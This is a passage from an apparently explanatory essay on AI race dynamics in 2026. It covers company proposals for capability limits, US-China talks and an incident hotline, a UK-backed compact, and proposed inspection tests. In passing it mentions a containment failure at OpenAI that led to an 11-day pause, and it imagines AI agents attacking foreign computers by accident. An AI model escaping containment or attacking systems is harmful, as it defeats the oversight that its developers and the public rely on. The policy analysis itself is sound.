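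On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. It argued that careful companies needed shared rules to avoid being left behind. The proposal is so far an offer to negotiate, and Constantin noted that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one didn't.

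### What governments did

The United States and China made a small start at a summit in Washington in September, where they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted statements from both governments confirming the agreement. The next talks were due by November. The agreement does not limit AI development or provide for inspections.

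A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers by accident, American officials could explain what had happened before Chinese leaders mistook it for an act of war. Governments that threatened each other's data centres would need such a channel even more.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control. About a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for closer cooperation. That rejection makes a treaty with inspections unlikely for now, and it is awkward for Americans who say that only China's refusal forces them to race. Xi's words don't show, however, that he would admit foreign inspectors.

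Britain has proposed a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Nobody has signed it yet. Its advantage is that it would bring in countries other than the two leaders, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expected that if only those two stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years.

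### Whose expectations 2026 supports

The year's events give the caution camp some reason for hope. By September, the leaders of four rival companies had said they wanted to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies restrain themselves when they believe the danger is high enough, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have moved opinion toward that belief.

But a company gives up very little by calling for everyone to slow down if it expects nobody to agree. OpenAI's pause is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up some of its own progress. Even so, the pause lasted only 11 days and followed a failure in the company's containment. A company that stops to repair a serious fault may still refuse to give up months of progress to guard against a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

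The competition camp was right to doubt that voluntary promises would soon slow the race. None of the agreements that companies or governments signed in these months limited the speed of AI development. But nobody has tried an agreement with a limit, inspections and penalties, so it is too early to conclude that rivals can't slow down together.

A joint slowdown is also more likely among American companies than between the United States and China. Congress could require every American company to slow down, and federal inspectors could check compliance without a foreign government's permission. The main obstacle is a lack of political will. An agreement with China would need political will too, along with inspections that neither country has shown it would accept.

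### How to find out

We would learn more from a joint test of inspections than from another summit statement. The United States and China could each let the other's inspectors monitor one large data centre, and the host could secretly start a forbidden training run there to see how long the inspectors took to find it. If they usually found it within weeks, while a cheating country would need six months to catch up, a pause would look much more practical. We would learn less about secret data centres, so each side should also try to locate sites that the other had deliberately left off its list.

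The next time a company pauses, outside auditors could compare how its rivals used their computing power before and during the pause. If the rivals put more of it into capability research, that would support the competition camp's fear that restraint just lets someone else take the lead. If they held steady or slowed down, informal restraint would look more promising. The pause would need to last longer than OpenAI's 11 days, which is too short for rivals to change their plans much.

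The clearest test of whether American companies can slow down together would be a law that limited capability research at every leading company, with audited records and fines large enough to deter violations. If companies obeyed the law for a year and still found ways to race, there would be much stronger reason to doubt that rivals can coordinate. If they slowed down, the remaining question would be whether China would accept similar limits, and American negotiators would have a working system to offer.
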